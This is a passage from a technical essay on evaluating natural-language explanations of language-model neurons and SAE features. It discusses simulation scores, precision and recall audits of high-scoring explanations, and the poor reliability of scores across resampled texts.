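One likely reason is that short texts have fewer tokens on which an explanation can falsely predict a firing. Suppose we score the example feature on 20 texts in which it fires once, always at the same strength, and five in which it never fires. The too-broad explanation would score about 0.92 if the texts were 17 tokens long and 0.76 if they were 64. Scores from texts of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even if the scoring is otherwise the same.

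These results don't show that published rankings of features are wrong. Across the 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new texts. In a test that Chen specified in advance, the stored scores partly followed the position of the peak, but the test did not show that this had changed the ranking. He also planted a position cue in real data. The test detected no harm in any of 200 trials, but the cue had barely changed the ranking, so we still don't know whether the test would detect a substantial change. Chen concludes only that the level of the scores on such data is weak evidence about the explanation.

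### Precision and recall of the highest scorers

A high correlation doesn't guarantee good precision or good recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured both for 300 neurons chosen at random from those in OpenAI's release whose explanations scored at least 0.8. By the paper's count, about 1,700 neurons, or the top 0.6%, met that threshold.

The researchers built two sets of test sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the ambiguous ones.

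The explanations averaged 0.64 in precision, 0.50 in recall and 0.56 in F1, compared with an average F1 of zero when the researchers paired neurons with random explanations. So even for the highest-scoring explanations, the neuron did not activate on about a third of the examples that fit, and about half of its activations were on examples that did not fit.

One explanation, for instance, is about reflexive pronouns. The neuron fired on "themselves" in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview". It also fired in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

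Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores were not better. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, although all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

The paper attributes the mismatch to the scoring texts. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", the score won't reflect the error unless one of the five random texts contains "2001".

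Oikarinen and colleagues also blame top-and-random sampling, which accounts for the low precision better than it accounts for the low recall. An explanation that misses half the firings can still score well if the missed firings are weak or if few of them appear in the sample.

Because the audit counted any activation above zero as a firing, faint activations could have lowered recall, but they were probably not the main problem. Learning a separate cut-off for each neuron raised average F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. If most of the missed firings had been much weaker than the covered ones, a higher cut-off should have helped more.

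These results are from 2023 and concern the neurons of an old model, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to SAE features or to explanations by current models. The same test can still be used on them, and it needs few examples. Suppose an evaluator randomly draws 20 firings of the example feature, plus 20 tokens from ordinary text that fit the explanation being tested. The peak-only explanation would cover about two of the 20 firings, with a 1% chance of covering more than five. The feature would fire on about two of the 20 tokens that fit the too-broad explanation. On the ten-text sample with five peaks, the peak-only explanation had a correlation of 1.00 and the too-broad one had 0.68.

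Deciding what an explanation covers is harder. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Here, "related food items" could mean all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and the choice changes both precision and recall. An evaluator should settle such questions before looking at the activations.

The same paper tested whether the explained neurons affect what the model does. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect. They also changed groups of neurons chosen by their explanations and simulation scores. On most tasks, changing these groups had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen groups. A high simulation score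 therefore did little to help find neurons that matter for a task, even when the explanation was about the right concept.

### Scoring again on different texts

If a simulation score describes a feature, it should stay roughly the same when an evaluator draws new texts in the same way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this on SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers took the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly, out of 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each, and drew ten of them at random. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation from those ten, and the researchers scored it. They made five draws for each feature, each with its own explanation and score.

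They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}} .$$

It is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every draw, and 0 if one draw's score gives no information about the next. For simulation scores, the estimates were −0.02 on Pythia-160M and −0.05 on Apertus-8B, since estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as two random selections would.

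The wording of the explanations was not the main cause of the variation in scores. When the researchers rephrased an explanation and scored it on the same texts, the intraclass correlations (ICCs) were 0.86 and 0.93. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but it scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

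The study also estimated how much each choice in the scoring process contributed to the variance of the scores. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance according to the main text, but 50% according to the detailed table in the appendix. The type of SAE accounts for far less, under 7% in the main text and 2% in the table.

It is doubtful that these are simulation scores in the usual sense. The study describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but its published prompt calls for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt, each correlation may be computed from about ten pairs of numbers instead of several hundred. With ten pairs and no real relationship, correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.33 around zero. Within each draw, the standard deviation of scores across features was between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance alone could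 explain much of the instability.

The choice of texts could make this worse. On Pythia-160M, the average score across the five draws was 0.19, while the same SAE averaged about 0.7 in the study's other experiments. This may be because the scoring texts in the draws all came from the 100 with the strongest activations.

For the example feature, the 100 strongest of 10,000 such texts would have peaks above about 1.2. The complete explanation applies to all 100, so a simulator that can't predict how strongly the feature fires would rate them all the same, and the correlation would be undefined. The peak-only explanation applies to about a third of them and would score 0.78 across the 100.

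If the draws for each feature were independent, the average over 239 Pythia features should change by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, but the five averages are 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Apertus-8B, a different model with different features, has similar averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13.

Something other than the features must have differed between the draws. For example, the program may have selected the same ranks in the same order for every feature, and the simulator's ratings may have depended on a text's position in the list. A rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing shifts common to all features would raise the ICC to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. Reliability would still be very poor, but the original estimates reflect these shifts as well as the choice of texts for individual features.

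The dominance of a few peaks could also cause such swings, but the study didn't test this. It probably wouldn't make them this large in an ordinary token-by-token score. If we draw ten ordinary firings of the example feature, the complete explanation's correlation is usually between about 0.65 and 0.85, depending on how strong the firings are, and would never be negative.

The study recommends repeating the scoring on several draws before comparing SAEs, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. Each draw in the study changed both the explanation and the texts, so an evaluator who wants to know why scores change should also draw new texts while keeping the explanation fixed. For a single feature, the evaluator can report the range of its scores across draws.

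Anyone with per-token activations can test whether a score depends on a few peaks by deleting the strongest firings and recalculating the correlation. In "Police records show she broke the world record", the simulator that found only the stronger firing scored 0.94. Deleting the last word, where that firing occurs, lowers its score to −0.24.

On an even sample of ordinary text, deleting the strongest tenth of the example feature's firings raises the complete explanation's score from 0.71 to 0.78. The peak-only explanation, which scored 0.74, then predicts zero everywhere, so its correlation is undefined. The too-broad explanation's score barely changes, from 0.22 to 0.24, so this test doesn't replace a check of precision. On a top-and-random sample, the deletion may leave no firings, in which case the original score contained no information about weaker activations.
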